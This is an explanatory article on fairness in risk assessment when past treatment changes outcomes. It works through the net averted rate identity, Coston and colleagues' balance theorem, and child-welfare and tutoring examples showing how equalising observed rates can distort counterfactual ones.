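P(Y=1 | A=a) = P(Y0=1 | A=a) − P(T=1 | A=a) · E[Y0 − Y1 | T=1, A=a]

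The last factor, E[Y0 − Y1 | T=1, A=a], is the average benefit among the treated members of the group. Multiplied by the share of the group who had treatment, it gives the net averted rate, N(a). In words:

observed base rate = counterfactual base rate − net averted rate

In the original tutoring example, 25% of group X had a tutor, and tutoring prevented failure for 80% of them. The net averted rate was therefore 25% × 0.8 = 20%, and failure fell from 40% to 20%. In group Y, 5% had a tutor, so the net averted rate was 5% × 0.8 = 4%, and failure fell from 40% to 36%.

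The rate is "net" because it subtracts harm from benefit. Suppose a school tutors 100 students from a group of 1,000 during their regular lessons. If 30 of them pass because of the tutoring and 10 fail because they missed the lessons, the net averted rate is 2%. If 30 pass and 30 fail for those reasons, it is zero, the same as in a group with no tutoring.

The identity assumes only consistency, so it holds however the school chose whom to tutor, and even if its records leave out something important. But nobody can calculate the net averted rate from exam results alone, because it depends on how tutored students would have done without a tutor.

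Subtracting the identity for one group from the identity for another gives a relation between three gaps:

gap in observed rates = gap in counterfactual rates − gap in net averted rates

Under observational parity, the gap on the left is zero, so the other two gaps are the same size. Counterfactual parity then holds exactly when the groups' net averted rates are equal. If those rates differ by 16 percentage points, so do the counterfactual base rates.

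Conversely, if counterfactual parity holds, observed rates are equal exactly when net averted rates are equal. In a pure prediction setting, such as booking places for a resit, the decision averts nothing in any group, so the two parities coincide.

Epidemiologists use a version of this identity to work out how many cases of a disease a harmful exposure causes. Gonçalves and Suzuki (2026), in *Effect Modification and Its Impact on Preventable and Attributable Fractions*, define the attributable fraction as the relative reduction in cases if nobody had been exposed. The numerator is the observed rate minus the rate without exposure, which equals the share of people exposed multiplied by the average harm to them. This is the net averted rate with its sign reversed. The denominator is the observed rate, so two groups with the same observed rate have equal attributable fractions exactly when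 they have equal net averted rates.

Gonçalves and Suzuki also give an example of how net averted rates can differ even when treatment is random. In their hypothetical trial, half the people at each of three risk levels receive a preventive treatment.

| | Highest risk | Middle | Lowest risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate among untreated people | 50% | 30% | 16% |
| Rate among treated people | 30% | 20% | 12% |
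| Observed rate | 40% | 25% | 14% |
| Net averted rate | 10% | 5% | 2% |

Because treatment is random, the rate among untreated people is the rate the whole group would have without treatment. Everyone has the same chance of treatment, but treatment prevents more cases where the risk is higher, so the observed gap between the highest and middle groups is 15 points instead of the 20 it would be without treatment.

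### Equal results and unequal need

Suppose we change only one number in the original tutoring example, so that 240 students in group Y would fail without a tutor instead of 400. The school still tutors 250 students in group X and 50 in group Y, all of whom would otherwise fail, and tutoring still works for 80% of them.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 240 |
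| Receive a tutor | 250 | 50 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 200 | 40 |
| Fail despite the tutor | 50 | 10 |
| Fail with no tutor | 150 | 190 |
| **Observed base rate** | **20%** | **20%** |
| **Net averted rate** | **20%** | **4%** |
| **Counterfactual base rate** | **40%** | **24%** |

Observational parity holds, but the counterfactual rates differ by 16 points. An administrator who assumed that equal results meant equal need might split next year's 300 tutoring places evenly. If need and success rates stayed the same, tutoring 150 students in each group would prevent 120 failures in each, leaving 280 students failing in group X and 120 in group Y.

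When treatment never causes a bad outcome, as in this example, the identity takes a simpler form:

observed rate = counterfactual rate × (1 − opportunity rate × success rate)

The opportunity rate is again the chance that a student in need gets a tutor, and the success rate is the share of those tutored students who pass because of the tutoring. Multiplying the two gives the share of all students in need who pass because of tutoring. This share is 50% in group X (200 of 400) and about 17% in group Y (40 of 240).

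Equal results therefore imply equal need if tutoring saves the same share of students in need in every group, unless it saves all of them. In that case nobody fails in any group, so the results are equal even if the need was different.

### The balance condition

Coston and colleagues' Theorem 1 reaches the same conclusion by comparing each group with the whole population. It assumes positivity, which here means that in every group, at least some of the people with each value of Y0 went untreated:

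P(T=0 | Y0=y, A=a) ≠ 0

The theorem states that if observational parity holds, counterfactual parity holds if and only if every group satisfies the balance condition:

P(Y1=1)·P(T=1 | Y1=1) − P(Y1=1 | A=a)·P(T=1 | Y1=1, A=a)
= P(Y0=1)·[P(T=1 | Y0=1) − P(T=1 | Y0=1, A=a)]

Coston and colleagues write the condition for any outcome value y. For a yes-or-no outcome, checking y = 1 is enough, because a group's rates of good and bad outcomes sum to 1.

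The first product on the left side, P(Y1=1)·P(T=1 | Y1=1), is the share of all people who both received treatment and had the bad outcome. The second product is the same share within group a. A school that recorded which students had a tutor could calculate both shares by counting the tutored students who failed.

The right side measures biased treatment assignment among people who would have the bad outcome without treatment. The term in square brackets is the chance that such a person in the whole population gets treatment, minus that chance in group a. The right side multiplies this difference by the overall counterfactual base rate. A school cannot find the right side by counting, because it depends on Y0 for tutored students, which the school does not observe.

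For group X in the example with 400 and 240 students in need, the calculation is:

- **Left side:** 60 of the 2,000 students (3%) failed despite having a tutor, compared with 50 of the 1,000 in group X (5%). The difference is −0.02.
- **Right side:** 640 of the 2,000 students (32%) would fail without a tutor. Of these, 300 (46.875%) had one, compared with 62.5% of those in group X. The result is 0.32 × (0.46875 − 0.625) = −0.05.

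The sides of the balance condition are unequal, so it fails, and the theorem correctly rules out counterfactual parity. For group Y they are 0.02 and about 0.083.

### Proof of the theorem

The proof is easier to follow with three abbreviations:

- f = P(T=1, Y1=1), the share of people who had treatment and the bad outcome anyway
- b = P(Y0=1), the counterfactual base rate
- u = P(T=0 | Y0=1), the share of people with Y0 = 1 who went untreated

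Each refers to the whole population, and f(a), b(a) and u(a) are the same quantities within group a.

By consistency, anyone with an observed bad outcome is either a treated person with Y1 = 1 or an untreated person with Y0 = 1. The observed base rate is therefore f + b·u in the population and f(a) + b(a)·u(a) in group a. Observational parity makes these equal, and rearranging gives the parity equation:

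f − f(a) = b(a)·u(a) − b·u

The left side of the balance condition is also f − f(a). On the right side, the chance of treatment for someone with Y0 = 1 is 1 − u in the population and 1 − u(a) in the group. The difference between them is u(a) − u, so the balance condition becomes:

f − f(a) = b·u(a) − b·u

The two equations differ only in that one has b(a) where the other has b.

**Counterfactual parity implies balance.** If counterfactual parity holds, b(a) equals b in every group. Substituting b for b(a) in the parity equation gives the balance condition.

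**Balance implies counterfactual parity.** If both equations hold, their right sides must be equal. Cancelling b·u leaves:

b(a)·u(a) = b·u(a)

Positivity guarantees that u(a) is not zero, so we can divide both sides by it. This gives b(a) = b for every group, which is counterfactual parity.

The argument also works starting from counterfactual parity. When b(a) equals b, the parity equation and the balance condition are the same equation, so observational parity holds exactly when balance does. This version doesn't need positivity because it involves no division.

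### Why the theorem and the identity agree

Subtracting the right side of the balance condition from the left shows how far a group is from satisfying it. Under observational parity, the parity equation gives the value of the left side, so the difference is:

left side − right side = [b(a) − b]·u(a)

According to the identity, when observed rates are equal, a group's counterfactual rate exceeds the population's by the same amount as its net averted rate does. If N is the net averted rate for the whole population, then:

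left side − right side = [N(a) − N]·u(a)

If u(a) is not zero, the two sides are equal exactly when N(a) equals N. If this holds for every group, all groups have the same net averted rate. Given observational parity and positivity, the balance condition and the identity therefore require the same thing.

The formula holds for group X. The group's net averted rate is 20%, which is 8 percentage points above the 12% for all 2,000 students, and 37.5% of its students in need had no tutor (150 of 400). Multiplying 0.08 by 0.375 gives 0.03, which is also the difference between −0.02 and −0.05.

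This formula also shows that the imbalance is a poor guide to the size of the hidden gap. Group X's need is 8 points above the population average, but the two sides of its balance condition are only 3 points apart. If the school had tutored more of group X's students in need but with less success, the two sides could have been even closer without any change in need. The difference in net averted rates gives the size of the gap directly.

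### What positivity does

Suppose a school has 1,000 students in group X and 1,000 in group Y. It tutors all of them, and 100 in each group fail. The observed failure rate is 10% in both groups, but without tutoring it would have been 40% in group X and 20% in group Y.

The balance condition holds in this school because both sides are zero. In each group, 10% of students had a tutor and failed, so the left side is zero. Everyone who needed a tutor had one, which makes the right side zero too. Without the positivity assumption, the theorem would wrongly imply that the groups had equal need.

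The proof fails where it divides by u(a), which is zero because every student in need had a tutor. The equation b(a)·u(a) = b·u(a) then becomes 0 = 0, which is true for any b(a). The exam results are all values of Y1, so they don't constrain Y0.

The identity still gives the right answer. The net averted rates are 30% and 10%, so the counterfactual rates must differ by 20 points. This requires only subtraction, so it holds whether or not anyone went untreated. Estimating the net averted rates would be harder, because this school has no untutored students to provide information about Y0.

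Coston and colleagues regard positivity as a mild assumption that holds wherever a risk assessment instrument is suitable. It would fail only if past treatment was perfectly targeted, so that every member of some group who would have had the bad outcome was treated, or if the reverse happened and every member who would have been fine was treated. For a yes-or-no outcome, only perfect targeting can break the proof.

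With two groups, the counterfactual rates could differ only if every student in need had a tutor in both groups. Suppose this were true in group X but not in group Y. The balance condition would hold automatically for group X, but it would still require group Y's counterfactual rate to equal the population's. Because the population's rate is an average of the two groups' rates, group X's would have to equal it as well.

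### Independence conditions

Checking the balance condition requires all the quantities in it, so Coston and colleagues also give two simpler conditions that together guarantee it:

- T is independent of A given Y0.
- Y1 and T are jointly independent of A.

If T is independent of A given Y0, treatment assignment is unbiased. The difference in square brackets is then zero, and so is the right side of the balance condition.

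Joint independence of Y1 and T from A means that every combination of the two is equally common in each group. In particular, the share of people who have treatment and the bad outcome anyway is the same everywhere, so the left side is zero. (A sentence in the paper's appendix has these the wrong way round, attributing the zero on the left to unbiased assignment. The slip doesn't affect the result, since both sides are zero either way.)

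Joint independence requires that the groups would have equal rates of bad outcomes if everyone were treated, and that people with the same Y1 have the same chance of treatment whatever their group. A school could therefore assign tutors without bias and still not satisfy joint independence.

Suppose a school tosses a coin for each student to decide who gets a tutor, and exactly half of each group of 1,000 gets one. In group X, 50% of students fail without a tutor and 10% fail with one. In group Y, the figures are 40% and 20%. Group X then has 250 failures among its untutored students and 50 among its tutored students, and group Y has 200 and 100. Both groups have an observed failure rate of 30%, but if no one had a tutor, 50% of group X and 40% of group Y would fail.

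Assigning tutoring by coin toss favours neither group, so the right side of the balance condition is zero. The left side for group X is 0.075 − 0.05 = 0.025, because tutoring works better there and fewer of its tutored students fail. The net averted rates are 20% in group X and 10% in group Y. Unbiased assignment is therefore not enough for equal observed failure rates to imply equal failure rates without tutoring.

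The independence conditions are also not necessary. They can fail because of people the balance condition leaves out. Suppose 400 of the 1,000 students in each group would fail without a tutor, the school tutors 200 of them, and tutoring works for 80% of those 200. Both groups then have an observed failure rate of 24% and a net averted rate of 16%. Now suppose tutoring would also have helped 160 of the 200 untutored students who failed in group X, but none in group Y. The groups would then have different failure rates if everyone had a tutor, so joint independence fails. The balance condition still holds because its left side includes only students who had a tutor.

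### Equal rates despite biased assignment

Equal observed rates can also imply equal rates without treatment when assignment is biased. Suppose two groups are the same size, and 400 students in each would fail without a tutor. The school tutors 200 of these students in group X, where tutoring works for half of them, and 125 in group Y, where it works for 80%. Tutoring prevents 100 failures in each group, so 300 students in each still fail.

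| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Students | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Would fail without a tutor | 400 | 400 |
| Receive a tutor | 200 | 125 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 100 | 100 |
| Fail despite the tutor | 100 | 25 |
| Fail with no tutor | 200 | 275 |
| **Observed base rate** | **30%** | **30%** |
| **Net averted rate** | **10%** | **10%** |
| **Counterfactual base rate** | **40%** | **40%** |

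A student who needs a tutor has a 50% chance of getting one in group X and a 31.25% chance in group Y, so T depends on A given Y0. Joint independence also fails, since 20% of group X had a tutor compared with 12.5% of group Y. But tutoring prevents 100 failures in each group, and both parities hold.

The balance condition also holds, although neither side is zero. Across both groups, 6.25% of students had a tutor and still failed, compared with 10% in group X, so the left side for group X is −0.0375. Across both groups, 40% of students would fail without a tutor, and 40.625% of those students had one, compared with 50% in group X, so the right side is 0.4 × (0.40625 − 0.5), which is also −0.0375. For group Y, both sides are 0.0375.

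The bias and the difference in success cancel only at these particular numbers. If the school had tutored 150 students in group Y instead of 125, it would have prevented 120 failures there, and the observed failure rate would have been 28%, compared with 30% in group X. Coston and colleagues see no reason to expect the two to cancel exactly in real data.

Equal rates also do not mean that the school has treated its students equally well. In group Y, 275 students who needed a tutor went without one, compared with 200 in group X. Both parities compare groups as a whole, so neither reflects that difference.

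### Other fairness measures

Coston and colleagues prove similar theorems for two standards that concern a model's errors. Predictive parity requires that, among people who receive the same prediction, the share with the bad outcome is equal across groups. Theorem 2 shows that parity measured against Y implies parity measured against Y0 under the same balance condition, applied separately to people with each prediction. The identity also applies within each prediction, so the net averted rates among flagged students, for instance, must be equal. Equalized odds requires equal true positive and false positive rates, so it compares people who had the same outcome. Treatment complicates this comparison because it changes who had each outcome, as when a tutor helps a student pass who would otherwise have failed. Theorem 3 therefore has a longer balance condition, which accounts for how common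 each observed outcome is in each group. The independence conditions that guarantee it are also stricter, and include both observational and counterfactual parity in base rates. Like Theorem 1, both theorems need a positivity assumption, and all three hold within any subset of people with the same recorded characteristics, such as students with poor attendance.

The identity also explains why a model can seem badly calibrated when it is not. *A Statistical Framework for Data-Driven Discovery of Differential Performance* (Neher and Wolfson, 2026) measures calibration in a group of patients by averaging the outcome minus the predicted risk. If a model correctly predicts untreated risk, this measure makes it appear to overestimate risk by the group's net averted rate. In the school where 400 students in group X and 240 in group Y would fail without treatment, such a model would appear to overestimate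 risk by 20 percentage points in group X and 4 in group Y. A model that predicted a 20% risk for everyone would look perfectly calibrated for both groups, while underestimating their untreated risk by those same amounts.

For this reason, Neher and Wolfson replace the observed outcome with an estimate of Y0. Their method, the "unfairness tree", then searches for groups in which a model performs differently, so auditors don't have to name them in advance. Auditors who compare only men with women, for example, could miss a difference in net averted rates between older and younger women.

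## How likely the balance is in real risk assessment

Coston and colleagues argue that groups with equal observed base rates will rarely have equal base rates without treatment. Decision makers often treat groups with equal need at different rates, and even when they don't, the treatment may work better for one group. Either problem violates the independence conditions, and the balance condition can then hold only if its remaining terms cancel exactly.

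### Unequal treatment at equal risk

Most studies of biased assignment compare people with similar recorded characteristics rather than people with the same Y0, and the two comparisons can give different answers.

Baron and colleagues made both comparisons in Michigan. The state's hotline passes each call to the screener who has been waiting longest, and local offices assign most investigations in rotation, so chance largely decides which official handles a case. Some officials' cases almost never end in foster care. Nearly all the children in those cases stay at home, so their outcomes show roughly how much risk all the reported children would face at home. The researchers extrapolated to an imaginary official whose cases never ended in placement, a method they adapted from research on bail decisions. They measured risk by whether a child was the subject of a new maltreatment investigation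 within six months.

Rittenhouse and colleagues applied the same idea to Allegheny County, using referrals that mostly alleged neglect. The county doesn't assign screeners at random, so they could only put bounds on the difference at equal risk. They defined risk as foster placement within six months if the child was initially left at home.

The table shows how much more often officials acted in cases involving Black children than in cases involving white children, in percentage points.

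| Decision | Study | No adjustment | Similar records | Equal risk if left at home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investigating a call, Michigan | Baron and colleagues | 5.3 | 3.7 | 5.0 |
| Foster placement after an investigation, Michigan | Baron and colleagues | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.7 |
| Investigating a referral, Allegheny County before its screening tool | Rittenhouse and colleagues | 10.9 | 6.4 | 8.8 to 10.5 |

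In all three rows, comparing families with similar records understates the bias. One reason is that records can reflect earlier bias. If an agency investigates Black families more readily, they build up longer histories, and comparing only families with equally long histories hides part of the difference. In Michigan, white children were also at slightly higher risk. An estimated 14.1% of them would have faced a new investigation if left at home, compared with 12.9% of Black children.

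After Allegheny County introduced the screening tool, the difference at equal risk fell to between 6.2 and 7.2 points. In the July 2026 version of their study, Rittenhouse and colleagues estimate that the raw gap for the highest-scoring referrals fell by 6.0 points, or 65%, a smaller reduction than in the 2024 version.

In another US county, Grimon and Mills (2025, *Better Together?*) found that Black children were nearly twice as likely to be investigated as other children with the same risk score. This comparison controls only for observed risk, and the sample included just 170 Black children. They found no such gap by sex, ethnicity or family income, so biased assignment may affect some pairs of groups and not others.

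The evidence from education is weaker. At the Ontario college that McConvey and colleagues studied, domestic students and students of traditional college age had the highest flag rates. The researchers could not control for need, so the difference could reflect bias or accurate targeting.

### Unequal benefit from the same treatment

Coston and colleagues describe a classroom where teachers assign a tutor at random, but the tutor helps only boys. Boys and girls there can fail at equal rates even if their failure rates would differ without the tutor.

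Suppose the class has 100 boys and 100 girls, and 60 of the boys and 30 of the girls would fail without a tutor. Half of each group gets the tutor, including half of those who would otherwise fail.

| | Boys | Girls |
|---|---|---|
| Would fail without a tutor | 60 | 30 |
| Of these, receive the tutor | 30 | 15 |
| Pass because of the tutor | 30 | 0 |
| **Observed failures** | **30** | **30** |

The observed failure rate is 30% for both boys and girls, although boys had twice the need. Assignment is unbiased, so the right side of the balance condition is zero. The left side for boys is 0.075, because 7.5% of the whole class had the tutor and still failed, but none of those students were boys.

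An auditor who checked only who got the tutor would find nothing wrong. The teachers see the problem when they compare results within each sex. The girls' failure rate is 30% with or without the tutor, while the boys' rate falls from 60% without the tutor to zero with one.

The evidence that real treatments work this unevenly is mixed. In a randomised trial with 4,681 children, Grimon and Mills tested giving child protection workers access to a risk score. They measured harm with an index based on hospital visits. Access to the score reduced harm overall, and the reduction appeared larger for girls and for Black, Hispanic and low-income children. If the estimates are accurate, the differences in harm between these children and others shrank by 50% to 80%.

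However, none of those changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. An earlier version of the paper reported a highly significant joint test, but the researchers later traced that result to a problem with a software command. The trial tested a tool for choosing whom to investigate, so it doesn't show whether an investigation itself helps some groups more than others.

Other studies give less reason to expect a difference by race. *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector* (Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo, 2026) reports a randomised evaluation of 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Giving supervisors a risk score reduced later maltreatment referrals, with no evidence that it widened racial disparities in decisions or outcomes. The effects may have been equal across racial groups, or the differences may have been too small for the trial to detect. Baron and colleagues cite earlier research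 that found foster care in Michigan had similar benefits for Black and white children.

An average effect can also hide differences between groups. Liu and colleagues cite a six-year randomised trial at Georgia State University, in which data-driven advising raised the graduation rate by 7 percentage points. The average would be the same if advising raised the rate by 14 points for half of the students and had no effect on the other half.

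The case for unequal treatment is much stronger than the case for unequal benefit, but unequal treatment alone is enough to violate the independence conditions.

### Why exact cancellation is unlikely

The balance condition can still hold if differences in how many people are treated and how much they benefit offset each other, as they did when tutoring 200 students in one group and 125 in the other prevented 100 failures in each.

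Coston and colleagues say there is "no semantic reason" for this kind of cancellation, meaning that nothing about what the terms mean makes them offset each other. For example, who gets a tutor might depend on a timetable, while who benefits depends on the tutor's skill, and there is no reason for the effects of the two to cancel.

This is a good reason not to assume that the terms cancel, but it does not prove that they can't. They could cancel without any coincidence if the school already tutors everyone whom tutoring would help. Suppose each group has 400 students who would fail without a tutor, 100 of whom would pass with one. The school tutors those 100 in both groups, plus another 150 in group X who fail anyway. Tutoring is then biased toward group X, because students in need are far more likely to get a tutor there, but it prevents 100 failures in each group, so the net averted rates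 are equal.

The Michigan results do not fit this pattern. Baron and colleagues found that the disparity in foster placement was concentrated among children who would have faced another maltreatment investigation if left at home. Officials placed 8.5% of the Black children in this group and 4.5% of the white children. Among children who would not have faced another investigation, the difference was about half a percentage point. The extra placements therefore went largely to children for whom placement could change the outcome.

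### How large the hidden gap can be

Two measured rates will almost never match exactly, so learning that the balance condition fails does not tell a school much. If net averted rates are 10.2% and 10.0%, two groups with equal exam results differ in need by only 0.2 percentage points, and few schools would change their plans over a difference that small.

The identity also limits how large the hidden gap can be. A treatment can prevent at most one bad outcome for each person treated, and cause at most one. A group's net averted rate therefore lies between minus its treatment rate and plus its treatment rate:

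−P(T=1 | A=a) ≤ N(a) ≤ P(T=1 | A=a)

If treatment prevents at least as many bad outcomes as it causes in each group, both net averted rates are zero or higher, so they can differ by at most the larger of the two groups' treatment rates. For example, if a school tutors 5% of one group and 3% of another, and their observed base rates are equal, their base rates without tutoring can differ by at most 5 percentage points.

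This limit applies only when the net effects have the same direction in both groups. If tutoring prevented failure for everyone tutored in the first group and caused it for everyone tutored in the second, the gap would be 8 points, the sum of the two treatment rates.

The gap in base rates without treatment can be small even when treatment is clearly biased, as in Michigan's foster care system. Only 2.6% of calls about Black children and 1.7% of calls about white children ended in placement. Placement can prevent a new investigation of the child's home but is unlikely to cause one, so if the observed rates of new investigations were equal, the rates without placement should differ by at most 2.6 percentage points.

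The estimates from Baron and colleagues suggest that it is much smaller. If placement always prevents a new investigation, the net averted rate is the share of children who would have faced one at home, multiplied by the share of those children whom officials placed:

- **Black children:** 12.9% × 8.5% ≈ 1.1%
- **White children:** 14.1% × 4.5% ≈ 0.6%

The difference is about half a percentage point. The bias matters a great deal to the families concerned, but it barely affects a comparison of base rates.

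The limit is much less useful for hotline investigations. In Allegheny County, screeners chose investigation for 44% of the referrals they had discretion over, so the treatment rate alone would allow a very large gap. The size of the gap depends on how much an investigation changes the outcome.

For cases on which screeners tend to disagree, Baron and colleagues estimated that an investigation changed the risk of later maltreatment by between −0.6 and +1.4 percentage points, with a standard error of 3 points on each figure. These results are consistent with an effect of up to about 7 points. Even if an investigation lowered risk by 7 points for everyone investigated, Michigan's 5-point difference in investigation rates would create a hidden gap of only about 0.35 points.

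This near-zero estimate also helps justify using the table's last column as evidence of biased investigation. The two studies hold constant the risk if a child stays at home, but the Y0 relevant to a hotline worker is the risk if no one investigates. These risks are equal only if an investigation that leaves the child at home doesn't change the risk.

An investigation may affect injuries more than repeat referrals. In the trial by Grimon and Mills, access to the risk score cut hospital admissions for injuries by 21% but had no significant effect on repeat referrals. Workers investigated different families but no more of them than before, which suggests that an investigation can protect some children from injury. The same biased investigations could therefore hide a larger gap between groups in injuries than in referrals.

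In the simulated school district that Mishler and colleagues describe, 24% of the minority group and 8% of the majority both need a tutor and have one. If tutoring works for a share s of the students who need it, the net averted rates are 0.24s and 0.08s. The difference between them is 0.16s, so it grows as tutoring becomes more effective. It is zero if tutoring never works, 4 percentage points if it works for a quarter of the students who need it, and 12.8 points if it works for 80%.

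A real programme with a modest effect falls near the low end of that range. Suppose advising like Georgia State's reached 60% of one group and 40% of another, and raised the graduation rate of advised students by 7 points in both groups. The net averted rates would be 4.2% and 2.8%, a difference of 1.4 points.

If a school assigns treatment at random, at the same rate in each group, and the treatment has the same average effect in each, the condition holds exactly. For example, if half of each group gets a tutor and tutoring prevents failure for 20% of those tutored, the net averted rate is 10% in both groups. If the treatment rates differ, the condition can fail even when assignment is random within each group. If a lottery gave tutors to half of group X and a quarter of group Y, tutoring would prevent failure for 10% of X and 5% of Y.

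### Child welfare data that were already balanced

Coston and colleagues tested fairness corrections only on simulated data. They explain in a footnote that they left out their Allegheny County records because base rates and error rates were already balanced by race. A method for equalising the rates would have had almost nothing to correct.

The footnote does not specify which base rates they compared. They probably meant observed rates, since the corrections equalise those. If so, the records show that observational parity can occur in real risk assessment data without adjustment.

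Equal observed rates do not show that the balance condition holds, because the county was more likely to investigate Black families. If investigation lowered the risk of another referral by the same amount for each investigated family, the net averted rate was higher for Black families. Equal observed rates would then mean that Black families would have had a higher rate of re-referral without investigation.

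Suppose that investigation lowered the chance of re-referral by 10 percentage points for both groups, and that the county investigated Black families 10.9 points more often, as in the referrals that Rittenhouse and colleagues studied. Equal observed re-referral rates would then hide a gap of about 1.1 points between the groups' rates without investigation. The gap could be smaller, or even zero, if investigation reduced re-referral less for Black families. To find out, a researcher would have to estimate the re-referral rate without investigation separately for each race.

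## What happened when observed rates were equalised

Coston and colleagues simulated their population, so they knew both potential outcomes for everyone and could see how a fairness correction affected each base rate. Both potential outcomes are also known in the first tutoring example, which is small enough to check by hand.

### The tutoring records after reweighing

In that example, 40% of each group would fail without a tutor, but 20% of group X and 36% of group Y actually failed. Reweighing brought both observed rates to 28% by giving each student a weight that depended only on their group and exam result.

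We find the counterfactual rates in the weighted records by adding up the weights of everyone who would fail without a tutor, including the students who passed only because they had one.

| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Failed | 200 × 1.4 = 280 | 360 × 7/9 = 280 |
| Passed because of a tutor | 200 × 0.9 = 180 | 40 × 1.125 = 45 |
| Would fail without a tutor | 460 | 325 |
| **Observed base rate** | **28%** | **28%** |
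| **Counterfactual base rate** | **46%** | **32.5%** |

Reweighing removed the 16-point gap between the groups' observed rates but created a 13.5-point gap between their counterfactual rates, which had been equal.

The new gap comes entirely from students who passed only because of tutoring. The weighting formula uses only exam results, so it treats these students like any others who passed. After weighting, each group has 280 failures, but group X also has 180 students who would have failed without tutoring, while group Y has 45.

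If treatment never causes a bad outcome, the same calculation works for any group:

counterfactual rate after reweighing = p + N(a) · (1 − p) / (1 − p(a))

Here p is the overall observed rate, p(a) is the group's own observed rate before reweighing, and N(a) is its net averted rate. For group X this gives 0.28 + 0.2 × 0.72 / 0.8 = 0.46. The ratio N(a) / (1 − p(a)) is the share of the group's good outcomes due to treatment. Reweighing therefore produces counterfactual parity only if that share is the same in every group. In the example, tutoring accounts for 25% of the passes in group X and about 6% in group Y.

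None of this changes the actual students, 40% of whom would still fail without a tutor in each group. The figures of 46% and 32.5% describe the weighted records, so they matter only if somebody uses those records. Suppose a developer trains a model on them with group membership as its only input. The developer might train it to predict exam results, or might first estimate Y0 for the tutored students and train it to predict that. If the estimates are perfect, the models predict these risks:

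| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Exam results, original records | 20% | 36% |
| Exam results, reweighted records | 28% | 28% |
| Y0, original records | 40% | 40% |
| Y0, reweighted records | 46% | 32.5% |

Reweighing introduces error into the model of Y0, which was correct before. But it corrects one error in the model of exam results, which had wrongly ranked group Y as needier. After reweighing, that model ranks the groups equally, although it still underestimates everyone's risk by 12 points.

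The improvement depends on the two groups having equal need. In the example where 400 students in group X and 240 in group Y would fail without a tutor, both groups had an observed failure rate of 20%. Because the observed rates are equal, every weight is 1, so reweighing changes nothing and the model still predicts the same risk for both groups.

### A simulated population of 100,000

Coston and colleagues generated 100,000 records. Each person has a risk factor Z, drawn from a standard bell curve, and belongs to one of two groups with equal probability. Writing σ(z) for 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), which turns any number into a probability, the rest of the simulation is:

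- P(Y0=1) = σ(Z − 0.5)
- P(Y1=1) = 0.1 × σ(Z − 0.5)
- P(T=1) = σ(Z − 0.5 + k·A), with k = 1.6

Treatment cuts everyone's risk by 90%. People at higher risk are more likely to be treated, and so are members of group A = 1. As a result, 71% of that group is treated, compared with 40% of the other. Z has the same distribution in both groups, so counterfactual parity holds by construction, and the rate without treatment is about 40% in each.

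These settings imply observed rates of about 11% in the more-treated group and 22% in the less-treated group. Reweighing made the observed rates equal but the counterfactual rates unequal, as Coston and colleagues show in a graph for a range of values of k. When k is zero, the groups already have equal observed rates and equal counterfactual rates. As k rises, the observed gap widens, and removing it by reweighing creates a counterfactual gap. At k = 1.6, the formulas above give counterfactual rates in the reweighted data of about 43% for the more-treated group and 36% for the less-treated group.

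The simulation confirms the algebra but gives little indication of how large the effect would be in practice, because few real programmes prevent 90% of bad outcomes. If treatment only halved the risk and everything else stayed the same, the reweighted rates would be about 41% and 38%, a gap of 3 percentage points instead of 7.

### Equalising error rates instead

Reweighing changes the data before training. Coston and colleagues also tested post-processing, which adjusts a finished model's scores. They used it to achieve equalized odds, meaning equal error rates across groups, measured against observed outcomes.

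The model gives probabilities instead of flags, so its error was measured with a generalised false negative rate, which is 1 minus the average score among people who have the bad outcome. For example, if students who fail have an average score of 0.45, the rate is 0.55.

The initial model of Y0 was already fair by the counterfactual measure. Its false negative rate among people with Y0 = 1 was 0.50 in both groups. Among people with an observed bad outcome, the rate was 0.58 in the more-treated group and 0.56 in the less-treated group.

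Treatment probably caused that small difference. It had prevented many bad outcomes among high-risk people, especially in the more-treated group. The bad outcomes that remained in that group's records came from people with lower scores, so the model seemed to miss more of them.

| False negative rate | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|
| Observed, before correction | 0.58 | 0.56 |
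| Observed, after correction | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| Counterfactual, before correction | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Counterfactual, after correction | 0.58 | 0.64 |

The correction removed an observed gap of 0.02 but created a counterfactual gap of 0.06. Among people who would have the bad outcome without treatment, the average score had been 0.50 in both groups. It fell to 0.42 in the more-treated group and 0.36 in the less-treated group. If treatment went to the people with the highest scores, those in the less-treated group would become even less likely to get it. Coston and colleagues conclude that the correction "compounded the discrimination in the treatment assignment".

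They repeated the test with weaker treatment and with less bias. The table shows the counterfactual false negative rates after correction. Before correction, these rates were all between 0.49 and 0.51.

| Treatment cuts risk by | Bias (k) | More-treated group | Less-treated group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 1.6 | 0.58 | 0.64 |
| 90% | 0.8 | 0.61 | 0.64 |
| 70% | 1.6 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| 70% | 0.8 | 0.64 | 0.65 |

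With the weaker treatment, the gap shrinks to 0.01, which is no larger than the differences some of these models had before correction. A treatment that prevents 70% of bad outcomes is still very effective, so this harm to the less-treated group may be negligible in most real programmes. However, the gap shrank because the more-treated group's rate got worse, while the other group's hardly changed. The correction still made the model worse at recognising need in both groups.

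### When a group ends up with less help

Mishler and colleagues simulated a school district in which a tool with equal error rates, measured against observed results, could leave the minority group with less help than before. They assume the tool flags 80% of the students who fail and 10% of those who pass, including those who passed only because of tutoring.

The share of students in need whom the tool flags depends on a group's opportunity rate (o) and on the treatment strength (s), which is the chance that tutoring works for a student who needs it. The calculation has three steps:

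1. Tutoring rescues a share o·s of the students in need. They pass, and the tool flags 10% of them.
2. The remaining share, 1 − o·s, fail. The tool flags 80% of them.
3. The total is 0.8 × (1 − o·s) + 0.1 × o·s.

Simplifying gives the true positive rate among those in need:

true positive rate = 0.8 − 0.7 × opportunity rate × treatment strength

The tool finds fewer students in need when past tutoring reached more students and worked better. In the simulated district, the opportunity rate was 60% for the minority group and 40% for the majority.

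| Treatment strength | Minority students in need flagged | Majority students in need flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 80% | 80% |
| 25% | 69.5% | 73% |
| 50% | 59% | 66% |
| 80% | 46.4% | 57.6% |
| 100% | 38% | 52% |
| **Had a tutor before the tool** | **60%** | **40%** |

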